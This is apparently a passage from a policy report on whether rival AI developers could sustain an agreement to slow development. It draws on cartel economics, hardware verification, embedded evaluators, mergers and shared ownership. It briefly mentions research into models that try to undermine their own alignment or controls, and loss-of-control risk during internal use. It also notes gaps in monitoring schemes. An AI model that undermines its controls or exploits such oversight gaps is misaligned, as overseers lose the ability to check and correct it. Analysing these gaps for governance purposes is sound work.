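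Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, drew a similarly sceptical conclusion from OpenAI's and Google's internal data. He compared the length of task that AI completed with 80 per cent reliability inside each company with the length that METR-style benchmark trends implied for the same models. The implied length was 33 times the length observed at OpenAI and 41 times that at Google. The length observed at OpenAI also grew much more slowly between June and October than the trends predicted. Naam had almost no data from Anthropic, and he considered the objection that Anthropic might be far ahead. If so, his evidence would support the case for a widening gap.

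Tests of research skill also give conflicting results. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended AI research tasks. The model designed the experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew the conclusions. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. But Owen's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) answered with an early "No". METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

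Most of the positive results come from work whose outcome is easy to check. Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, and noted that all of them lean heavily on programming and mathematics. Some AI research is also easy to check, such as making training code run faster, but it can take months to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

By a rough test, Anthropic's speed-up has not yet produced a widening lead among public models. Suppose a rival was level with Anthropic in October 2025 and kept to the old pace for a year while Anthropic went 1.9 times as fast. The rival would have ended the year where Anthropic was after 6.3 months (12/1.9), leaving it 5.7 months behind. But Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind at release, and Google and OpenAI were within five points of Anthropic on the Intelligence Index.

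So either the rivals sped up too, or the gap is between models that the public cannot use. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. METR's possible explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. With public models alone, one could still argue that there was a single jump and the pace otherwise stayed the same.

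### What closes gaps and what widens them

Followers catch up partly by copying. A developer can ask a rival's model many questions and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities, but it works only on models that the leader lets others use, and it passes on only what those models can do. A follower that relied on it would get close to the leader and stay just behind, much as the measurements show.

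Knowledge also moves through published research and people. Segal noted that China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, while the United States attracts the most talented, so people who have worked at the frontier have colleagues and job offers in both countries. Open weights spread only some of the knowledge behind a model. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires, so other developers got the finished model without the information needed to build the next one.

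Repeating a result is also cheaper than getting it first. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, and its analysis of DeepSeek-R1 described the model as rivalling OpenAI's o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Theft would be even faster, and Lifland and colleagues thought that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

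Computing power is the main force working against leads closing. In May 2025, by Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the chips that train and run AI models, and China had 15 per cent. The Chinese developer Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026). Moonshot released the model's weights, so other companies could run it on their own machines, which spread it further than Moonshot could have alone. But Moonshot did not get those users' data, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* predicted that closed developers could gain a lasting advantage by training directly on feedback from their users.

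Chips would matter even more if AI did most of the research. Developers would need them to run AI researchers as well as experiments, so a developer with five times as many chips as a rival could also run more researchers. This is the most plausible way for today's steady lag to become a compounding lead, although nobody has shown that this has begun.

Leaders can also block the ways followers learn from them. When Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, it described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Keeping the best model for internal use goes further, because followers must be able to query a model to distil it. This secrecy also makes an agreement to slow down harder to verify.

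Followers depend heavily on leaders' product releases and published results, or on theft, to catch up, but leaders don't depend heavily on any of these to pull further ahead. Followers could stay a few months behind for years while leading companies sell their best models, then quickly fall further behind if those companies stop selling them.

### What would settle the question

The decisive measurement would be the lag in months between several developers' best internal models, compared on the same private tests over a year in which AI research was clearly speeding up. If the leader's AI sped up its own research and the results stayed inside the company, the lag would lengthen while the doubling time shortened. A lag that stayed at three or four months would mean that followers were speeding up at the same rate, so whatever was accelerating research was spreading between companies. Followers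 would still fall further behind in ability, because each month of lag would represent more progress, but no developer's own AI would be speeding it up more than its rivals. If the lag shrank to a few weeks and new companies kept joining the leaders, the case for an open race would be much stronger.

Public data can give an early hint of whether a lead is compounding. Since 2024, the lags Raschka reports for Chinese models at release have mostly been between two and six months. If several flagship Chinese releases in a row lagged by eight or nine months while METR's doubling time kept falling, that would be good evidence of a compounding lead. One or two such lags would not be enough, because a single delayed release can add months.

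The public measure would fail in the case that matters most, which is if the leading companies stopped releasing their strongest models. Followers would close in on the best public models, so the measured lag would shrink while the real one grew. Only evaluators with access inside several companies could see the difference. They would need to publish only how many months apart the companies were, not the scores.

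## Whether cheating can be detected before it pays

The cartel model gives a simple measure of the damage that slow detection does to an agreement. A firm that undercut its partners earned 1 for a single period. If they take k periods to notice, it earns 1 in each of them, which is worth (1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ). Keeping the agreement is worth (1/n)/(1 − δ) to each of n equal firms, so the cartel lasts only if

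δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n

For three firms, the discount factor δ has to be at least 0.67 with a one-period delay, 0.82 with two periods and 0.90 with four. If the periods are months and firms discount only for interest, they can easily meet all three thresholds.

Slow detection does more harm when the contest may end. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance each quarter that one firm wins outright. Three firms then need a quarterly discount factor of at least 0.74 if they notice cheating after one quarter, and at least 0.97 if they notice after three. If they take a year to notice, no discount factor is high enough.

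A cheater's head start lasts until the others respond, even if they detect the cheating sooner. If a developer catches a rival after one month but needs another five to prepare a large training run, the rival has had six months.

### False alarms

Even a quick signal may be ambiguous. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models a cartel whose members can't see how much the others produce. They see only the market price, which falls when a member secretly overproduces but also when demand is weak. Whenever the price drops below a set level, they all compete for a fixed time and then return to the agreement. In equilibrium nobody cheats, yet price wars still break out when demand is weak. These price wars are necessary because cheating would be profitable if the members excused every low price that weak demand could explain.

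A rival's unexpectedly strong model is ambiguous evidence of cheating, as a low price is, because it may come from a secret training run or from a good idea. In the earlier game, a developer gets 5 in a year when it cheats, 3 when both sides keep the agreement and 1 after a breakdown. Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.8, and the chance of an alarm is 50 per cent in a year when one developer cheats and 10 per cent in a year when neither does. If any alarm ends the agreement for good, keeping it is worth 12.1, compared with 15 under perfect information. Cheating for a year is worth 11.9, so the agreement just holds. If the chance of a false alarm rises to 15 per cent, keeping the agreement is worth 11.25 and cheating is worth 11.5, so the agreement fails even though the chance of catching a cheat is still 50 per cent.

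In Green and Porter's model, a cartel limits its losses from false alarms about cheating by ending each price war after a while. Two AI developers would find this harder to copy, because a year of racing would leave both with more capable models even after they stopped.

### Models that rivals cannot see

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's main model see each other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh also studied a version in which a company keeps a new AI model internal for a fixed time, L, before deploying it. The AI model earns money, adds to the danger and becomes visible to the rival only after deployment.

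If a firm secretly starts racing, its rival notices after a lag L and races too. Both have the same top speed, so the first firm keeps its lead permanently. A longer lag makes this lead larger and cheating more valuable. When the hazard is between a lower and an upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is no longer than L*, the lag at which cheating and pacing are worth the same. Below the lower cutoff, pacing is not an equilibrium however short the lag. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can be an equilibrium at any lag, because a firm would rather keep to the safe pace even if its rival raced.

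Take the numbers from the earlier example, with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5. With a constant hazard λ, cheating is worth

B(L) = 1/(λ + 1.5) − e^(−(λ + 1.5)L) × [1/(λ + 1.5) − 1/(λ + 2)]

and pacing is worth 0.40. At a hazard of 0.9, cheating is worth 0.345 when there is no lag and approaches 0.417 as the lag grows. It passes 0.40 at a lag of about 0.61.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can hold (L*) |
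|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing cannot hold |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any lag |

Fudenberg and Koh did not publish these limits, which are calculated here from their formula. The limits are in the model's units of time. If one unit were a year, racing firms' profits would grow 2.7-fold a year, and L* would be about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and about one month at 0.6.

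Companies can take much longer to detect a rival's cheating if AI changes their profits more slowly. Suppose instead that racing raises a company's profit at 30 per cent a year, a rival's racing lowers it at 20 per cent, and both discount at 20 per cent. With safety again at half speed, L* is about four years at a hazard of 10 per cent a year and eight months at 6 per cent.

The model probably understates the danger from secrecy, because it treats an AI model as harmless until its developer deploys it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control may arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. In that case, a developer that cheats endangers everyone before others can react. It also endangers itself sooner, which gives it some reason not to cheat.

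Delayed news also does harm when firms want to stop. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh found that even when news travels fast enough for both firms to stop eventually, they go further than they would with instant news, because each would like to stop second. Under a technical condition on profits, the expected overshoot has an upper bound proportional to the average delay.

Nobody outside the companies knows how long the lag is between their internal and public models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. If that is right, either company could build a considerable lead before customers or rivals saw any of it.

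### What leaves a trace

Chips and data centres are the easiest things to monitor. A few factories make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre takes a long time to build and uses a lot of power. Rivals can therefore learn about new capacity before anyone trains a model on it, although this knowledge alone does not delay the project.

Training runs are hard to detect from outside a data center, because the same chips can also serve customers or run AI systems that do research, and the building looks much the same in each case. An agreement can limit the number of calculations in a run, but inspectors need records from the operator or from the chips themselves to check the limit. Anyone can test a model once it is deployed, but its developer decides when to deploy it.

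Research methods leave the least trace, because a better algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads and some code. Such an algorithm lets a developer get a stronger model from a training run of permitted size, so a limit on computing power restrains progress less and less as methods improve, even if everyone obeys it.

Since monitoring will always miss something, the terms of an agreement matter too. One argument is that the best agreement gives the first defector the least advantage. In the example with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, reducing the cheat's payoff from 5 to 4 lowers the required discount factor from 0.50 to 0.33. Alternatively, if developers are as patient as before, they could take almost 60 per cent longer to catch a cheat and the agreement would still hold.

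If a pause in AI development stops both sides from training large models but lets them keep buying chips, whoever leaves first can switch on an enormous stock of chips the same day. If the pause also stops both sides from adding chips, a defector has to buy and install them first, which takes months and is easy to notice. This difference is also why growth in computing power shortened the pause in Gan's model.

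The stricter version would also mean giving up more, because a cap on chips would hold back the use of existing AI as well as the training of new models. The terms that best discourage defection may therefore be the hardest to get anyone to sign.

### Checks built into chips

*Part III* of a series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting AI chips with a second processor that lets others verify what the chip has done and will do. A tamper-proof enclosure would disable the device if someone tried to open it. Governments could then check, for example, that a training run had followed agreed safety rules without relying on the developer's word.

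Such a device can help an agreement by reporting forbidden work, which shortens the delay before others respond, or by blocking it, which reduces what a cheat can gain. But many countries would be reluctant to buy chips that could block their work, especially if a rival had helped to design them.

To address this distrust, Aarne and Petrie suggested that two hostile blocs could each make a guarantee processor. Both processors would check the same work, and the device would lock itself if their results differed, so neither bloc could benefit from a hidden flaw in its own processor. They thought this might raise the added cost of security from 5 to 10 per cent, but did not think the increase would rule out the design.

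The harder task is keeping compromised or unregistered chips out of the system. Inspectors would watch the factories, several parties would test the processors, and a registry would track chip factories, chips and data centres. Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If they always recognised a compromised device, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one from a batch of 1,000, a 99 per cent chance for a batch of 5,000, and only a 1 per cent chance for a batch of ten.

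Such sampling would therefore work best against someone who needed thousands of rigged chips for a secret training run. It would do little against theft, since a single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the system, according to Aarne and Petrie. It would also miss chips that never had the extra processor, including those that developers already own. Aarne and Petrie suggested registering these chips and expected intelligence agencies to look for secret stockpiles.

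They accepted that small amounts of unregistered computing power would escape, but thought the system could probably still govern the most powerful models. That is reasonable while frontier training needs enormous clusters, but less so as methods improve and a small hidden cluster can do more. The scheme also needs time. Aarne and Petrie thought governments could set up a basic version fairly quickly with existing security technology, but that existing commercial designs were probably not secure enough for rival states to trust in the long run.

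### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators can be placed inside a company faster than new chips can be designed. In September 2026 Amodei called for embedded evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access to check that companies were keeping their safety commitments. He called this the key step in making any promise to pace development verifiable, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

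Anthropic began with METR in October. Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic may require them to remove some sensitive material but cannot veto their reports (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026).

These terms were a clear improvement on the earlier ones, under which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* using only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or redacted any part of their review, but it did neither.

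OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, got six weeks starting in early December. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one internal-only model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They may ask for more access, which OpenAI can refuse, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Apollo Research may publicly explain the limits on its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded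 Evaluations* (2026).

| Evaluator | Length and access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Ongoing; employee-like | May require some redactions; no veto |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; selected models and evaluations | May request redactions; no results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months; access within an agreed scope | Apollo may explain the limits on its work |

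Critics thought OpenAI had promised more than this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, saying that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI answered that no standards for such work existed yet, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that the programme existed but thought it did not meet Altman's pledge.

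The important question for an agreement on speed is whether rivals would learn about hidden models sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggested that embedded evaluators could shorten or even eliminate the detection lag. That works only if the evaluators are allowed to tell others how capable an undeployed model is. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. It can give its full findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that doesn't help a competitor deciding whether to keep its own promise.

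METR's work at Anthropic comes closer, since it produced a public figure for how fast the company was progressing, but most of the evidence behind that figure stayed secret. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety-relevant information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. A rival would want those details to check a speed limit. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing.

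A rival would have to trust METR instead of checking for itself. METR is one of the assessors for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it could in principle assure each company that the other was keeping to a limit. Both companies would have to give it the necessary access and permission to report, and neither company's programme was set up to police a shared limit.

### What the evidence would not settle

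Even complete access would leave some breaches in doubt. Suppose an agreement barred developers from progressing more than twice as fast as they did before AI began to help. METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at 1.5 to 2.8 times, so the company could have been well inside that limit or well over it. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Brinsa compares two versions of Anthropic's own account. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic said it was plausible that it had exceeded that factor. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the indicators.

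METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Green and Porter's problem would then arise even among honest developers. Reading the evidence strictly would punish companies that had kept the agreement, while reading it leniently would let companies gradually exceed the limit.

Evaluators also see only what a company has, so they can't rule out a secret government project elsewhere or tell whether a company that is complying today plans to leave next month. Inspectors under arms treaties also have trouble judging intentions, but the missiles they count are easier to track than ideas.

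Good evidence may also come too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days later. A monitor dedicated to enforcing a speed limit might be faster than METR, which was reviewing a risk report. But METR's assessment of the company's speed also took eleven weeks, nearly as long as the final three months, when most of the hazard falls in Gan's full-speed case.

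## Mergers, shared owners and shared suppliers

The number of developers could shrink even if no developer cheats or wins. Two developers might merge because they would earn more together, or one might stop training frontier models and rent its chips to the others. Companies that remain separate might also compete less if they share owners or depend on the same suppliers.

### When a merger pays

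Rivals do not always gain by merging. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds studied this in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* (1983) using the Cournot model, in which firms sell the same product, each chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose the price is 1 minus total output, and production costs nothing. If the other firms together produce R, a firm that produces q earns q(1 − R − q), which is highest when q = (1 − R)/2. When all n firms choose this way, each produces 1/(n + 1), the price is also 1/(n + 1), and each earns 1/(n + 1)².

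Three firms therefore earn 1/16 each, or 0.188 in total. If two of them merge, the market has two firms that earn 1/9 each. The merging pair's combined profit falls 11 per cent, from 0.125 to 0.111, while the third firm's profit rises from 0.063 to 0.111. The merged firm produces less than its two parts did, which raises the price, and the third firm responds by producing more. If all three merge, there is no outsider, and total profit rises from 0.188 to 0.25.

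In this model, a merger of m firms out of n is profitable only if (n + 1)² is greater than m(n − m + 2)². A merger of four firms out of five breaks even, and a merger of less than 80 per cent of the firms always loses money. With three or four firms, only a merger of all the firms is profitable, so the field would either stay as it is or go straight to monopoly.

With more firms, each has a reason to stay out while the others merge. If five of six firms merge, their joint profit rises only from 0.102 to 0.111, but the sixth firm's profit rises from 0.020 to 0.111.

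Whether a merger is profitable depends on how firms compete. If they sell somewhat different products and compete on price, rivals usually respond to a merged firm's higher price by raising their own, so a merger of two firms can be profitable. If they sell identical products and undercut one another down to cost, a merger of two firms out of three adds no profit, because the two that remain still undercut each other. AI developers are probably somewhere between these cases.

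Salant and his co-authors also assume that merging saves no money, which describes AI poorly. If each of the three firms must pay a fixed sum to train its model, and a merged firm trains only one model, then a merger of two firms is profitable when training costs more than 0.014, or 22 per cent of what each firm earns before paying for training. Frontier developers very probably spend a larger share than that on training.

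*Oligopoly and the Incentive for Horizontal Merger* (Perry and Porter, 1985) gives another reason to merge. In its model, the industry's capital is fixed, and a firm that owns more of it can expand more cheaply. A merged firm combines the capital of both its parts, so it is larger than its rivals. Suppose each of three firms pays q² to produce q units. If two merge, they can split production between their two sets of equipment and pay only q²/2. Their combined profit rises from 0.1111 to 0.1116, so pooling capital turns the loss from merging into a tiny gain.

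Chips and experienced researchers are both scarce because nobody can quickly make more of them. The shortage can be expensive. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17.0 billion. It spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter.

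However, developers can gain scale without merging. *Internal versus External Growth in Industries with Scale Economies* (Mermelstein, Nocke and colleagues, 2018) models firms that lower their costs by merging or by building capacity, whichever is more profitable. AI developers can also rent chips from one another and hire one another's staff.

### Mergers and new entrants in 2025 and 2026

By December 2026, the leading American developers had not merged with one another. In February 2025 Elon Musk, who owned the rival AI developer xAI, led a group that offered $97.4 billion for control of OpenAI, but OpenAI's board refused.

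SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI on 2 February 2026 (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). The deal valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion (Bloomberg, 2026, *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). SpaceX had not been developing frontier models, so the purchase did not change the number of frontier developers, but it gave one of them a richer owner.

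SpaceX then bought Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, for $60 billion in shares. The companies signed a binding deal in June (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*) and completed it on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*). Cursor said the deal would give it access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world" so that it could build stronger models (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*), which is the reason Perry and Porter's model suggests.

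Cursor was mainly a toolmaker, so the purchase probably removed a possible future rival rather than an existing one. Das Varma and De Stefano (2022) found that a merger can make later entry less likely even when it raises no ordinary concern about prices or quality.

Large companies have also absorbed start-ups without buying them. In December 2025 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, took a non-exclusive licence to the technology of Groq, a smaller chip designer, and hired its founder and several other executives. This structure is attractive because companies must report a merger to regulators, who can block it, while a licence followed by some hiring looks like two ordinary business decisions (Stanciuc 2026, *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*). Groq still exists but may be less able to compete than before.

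Groq made chips, so its deal did not reduce the number of model developers. A closer precedent is Inflection, a start-up that trained its own large models. In March 2024 Microsoft licensed Inflection's technology and hired its chief executive and most of its staff, and Inflection stopped competing to build frontier models. A developer that is running out of money could leave the field in the same way.

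New developers have also been reaching the frontier or trying to, including Moonshot with its Kimi models and Amazon with Ergo. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, a young American company building open-weight models, agreed to pay SpaceX $150 million a month for computing power through 2029, or $6.3 billion in total. That is enough for a serious attempt at the frontier, but far less than the leaders spend.

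The leaders have had little trouble raising money to stay independent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion in October 2026. The company went public on 19 November, and *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion. Suppliers bought another $26 billion of shares at the IPO price.

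A hostile takeover of Anthropic would be very difficult. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company that the co-founders organised, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A rival that bought every other share could still be outvoted on those matters.

### Rivals that own and supply one another

Independence in voting does not mean independence in business. Anthropic's largest outside shareholders and suppliers include companies that sell competing models.

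| Company | Competing models | Stake in Anthropic at its listing | Computing power Anthropic buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Nova | 14.6%, non-voting | At least $110bn, May 2026 to April 2036 |
| Google | Gemini | 13.4%, non-voting | At least $121.3bn, April 2026 to July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Grok | None reported | About $3.1bn a month at full delivery |

Amazon holds notes that would raise its stake in Anthropic to 23.6 per cent if it converted them all, although a cap prevents this for now. Microsoft and Nvidia bought Anthropic shares in the $26 billion placement, and Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI. Lichtenberg quotes Anthropic's warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

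A stake in a rival gives its owner a reason to compete less hard, because the owner bears part of the loss it causes the rival. In the earlier repeated game with payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, and 0 for a developer that is cheated, if Google counts 13.4 per cent of Anthropic's payoff as its own, keeping the agreement is worth 3.4 a year to Google, and a breakdown is worth 1.13 a year. Cheating still brings 5. The lowest discount factor at which Google would keep the agreement falls from 0.50 to 0.41. Anthropic owns no comparable share of Google, so its threshold stays at 0.50, and an agreement needs both to be patient enough. The stake would therefore help an agreement last only if Google were the party more tempted to cheat.

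Economists disagree about whether shared ownership reduces competition in practice. In *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), Azar, Schmalz and Tecu studied American airlines, whose largest shareholders were often the same investment funds. They estimated that fares were 3 to 7 per cent higher on the average route than they would have been under separate ownership. Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone reanalysed the airline data and attributed the link between ownership and fares to changes in airlines' market shares, not to ownership itself. Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson found that a model in which companies ignored their shareholders' stakes in rivals fitted breakfast cereal prices better than one in which companies took those stakes into account.

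Even if Azar and his co-authors are right, their evidence applies only loosely to AI. The airlines' shared owners were funds that had votes but no airline of their own. Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they control its access to chips and to many of its customers. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up about 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023.

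Suppliers also profit when developers grow quickly, which works against an agreement to slow down. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The chip company Broadcom lets Anthropic pay for chips with notes whose 9 per cent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. If all $42 billion of notes were outstanding for five years, the debt would grow to about $65 billion.

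Anthropic's commitments for computing power totaled $895.4 billion in November 2026, by Rijo's count. Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it uses the chips, so slowing down would save it little money. A slowdown would be less expensive if demand were strong enough for Anthropic to use its idle training chips to serve customers.

Dependence on a supplier that is also a rival can threaten a developer's survival. SpaceX began renting its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month after technical problems made the site hard to use for its own Grok models, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The deal has since grown. Either side can end one agreement with 90 days' notice from January 2027 and the other from March, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), so SpaceX could withdraw all this capacity by the end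 of May. At full delivery, Anthropic would be paying about $9.3 billion a quarter for it, more than half of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic would struggle to replace that much capacity quickly.

SpaceX would lose a lot by doing this, which makes the threat less believable. It earned more than half its revenue from renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, as Udinmwen (2026) reported in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*. The two sides depend on each other, so each has a reason to keep the other in business.

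Shared suppliers could also make an agreement easier to monitor. A cloud company that serves several developers knows how much of its computing power each one uses, so it could notice a large secret training run sooner than a rival could. But it could not see work done on a developer's own chips, and a supplier that also develops models might use the information for its own benefit.

### What merger law can stop

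American merger law makes an open merger between two leading developers difficult. Regulators often measure concentration by adding up the squares of firms' market shares in percentage points. A market with five equal rivals scores 5 × 20², or 2,000. If two of them merge, the score rises to 40² + 3 × 20², or 2,800. Under their 2023 guidelines, American regulators presume harm if a merger raises the score by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. Courts can accept a rebuttal, and may be more willing to if one of the firms is about to fail.

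Much less law covers the other ways the field could narrow. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia a formal request for information about the Groq deal, but Stanciuc noted that a non-exclusive licence doesn't transfer control of a company, which is generally the test in antitrust law. The department might seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal. Britain's competition authority went further in 2024, when it decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff counted as a merger, though it cleared the merger because it saw no serious threat to competition.

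Partnerships have also mostly escaped merger control. The British authority decided in 2024 that neither Amazon's nor Google's partnership with Anthropic qualified for a merger investigation, though both stakes have since become far more valuable. In January 2025, staff at the American competition agency, the FTC (2025), warned that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could affect rivals' access to chips and engineers, make it harder for developers to switch suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information. Their report did not restrict any partnership. INET had already urged authorities to examine such deals even when they fall below the usual thresholds for merger review.

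Blocking mergers doesn't guarantee that the number of developers will stay the same, because no competition authority can make a company keep training frontier models. SpaceX could decide to stop training them and earn its income by renting computing power to its rivals. According to Udinmwen, Musk has warned that renting out computing power might be more profitable than developing new AI.

One such exit would not be a trend, since Moonshot and Amazon have recently moved closer to the frontier. The useful measure is the number of separately controlled companies that train their own models and are within, say, six months of the leader. If two or three of them left that group within two years, whether by merging, licensing away their technology or switching to renting out computing capacity, and no newcomer replaced them, that would be good evidence that the field was narrowing for commercial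 reasons. A stable number would be less reassuring if most of the companies came to depend on one supplier that could cut them off at short notice.

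## How long cartels last and what ends them

Game theory shows when rivals could keep an agreement, but not how often they do. The best evidence on that comes from companies that agreed to fix prices or divide markets. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) compares studies of cartels from 1819 to the 1990s. The cartels lasted about five years on average across all the studies, but 3.7 years in the sample with the shortest-lived cartels and 10 years in a sample of Japanese export cartels with government support.

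Cartel lifespans vary widely around these averages. Many cartels collapsed within a year, but the De Beers diamond cartel lasted about a century before its first breakdown. Cartels are roughly as durable as new companies, since about 62 per cent of firms that entered American industries between 1963 and 1982 left within five years. But some cartels continue to exist formally after they stop affecting prices, so a long life doesn't prove that a cartel succeeded.

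Later samples have similar averages. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (Levenstein and Suslow 2010) covers 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7 and a range of 1 to 29. *Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow 2015) covers 524 American cartels prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. The 490 with known dates lasted 6.15 years on average.

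Both of these samples include only cartels that the authorities caught. Levenstein and Suslow suspected that this overstates how long cartels last, because very short ones may escape notice. Other economists suspected the opposite, because a cartel that nobody catches can keep going. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration of All Cartels?*, showed that there is no bias if every cartel has the same yearly chance of collapse and the same chance of discovery. If cartels differ, the bias can go either way, but Harrington and Wei estimated that it is modest. After correcting for it, they estimated that a cartel has a 17 per cent chance each year of collapsing or being discovered.

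If a cartel has a 17 per cent chance of ending each year, it has a 69 per cent chance of lasting two years and about a 2 per cent chance of lasting twenty. An AI agreement as durable as a typical cartel would therefore probably last long enough for Amodei's purpose but not for Belfield's. The 17 per cent rate may be too high for a lawful agreement, because it includes cartels that ended when the authorities discovered them. It may also be too low, because it leaves out attempts that failed before they became cartels.

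### Entry, quarrels and cheating

| Sample | Cheating or quarrels among members | Entrants or substitutes | War and other outside shocks | Prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 international cartels, 1819–1964 | 43% | 26% | 30% | Not listed |
| 71 international cartels, 1920–1939 | 24% | 16% | 42% | 18% |
| 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries | About a third, mostly quarrels | Just over a third | 15% | Just over 10% |
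| 81 prosecuted international cartels | 7% | 9% | Not listed | 81% |

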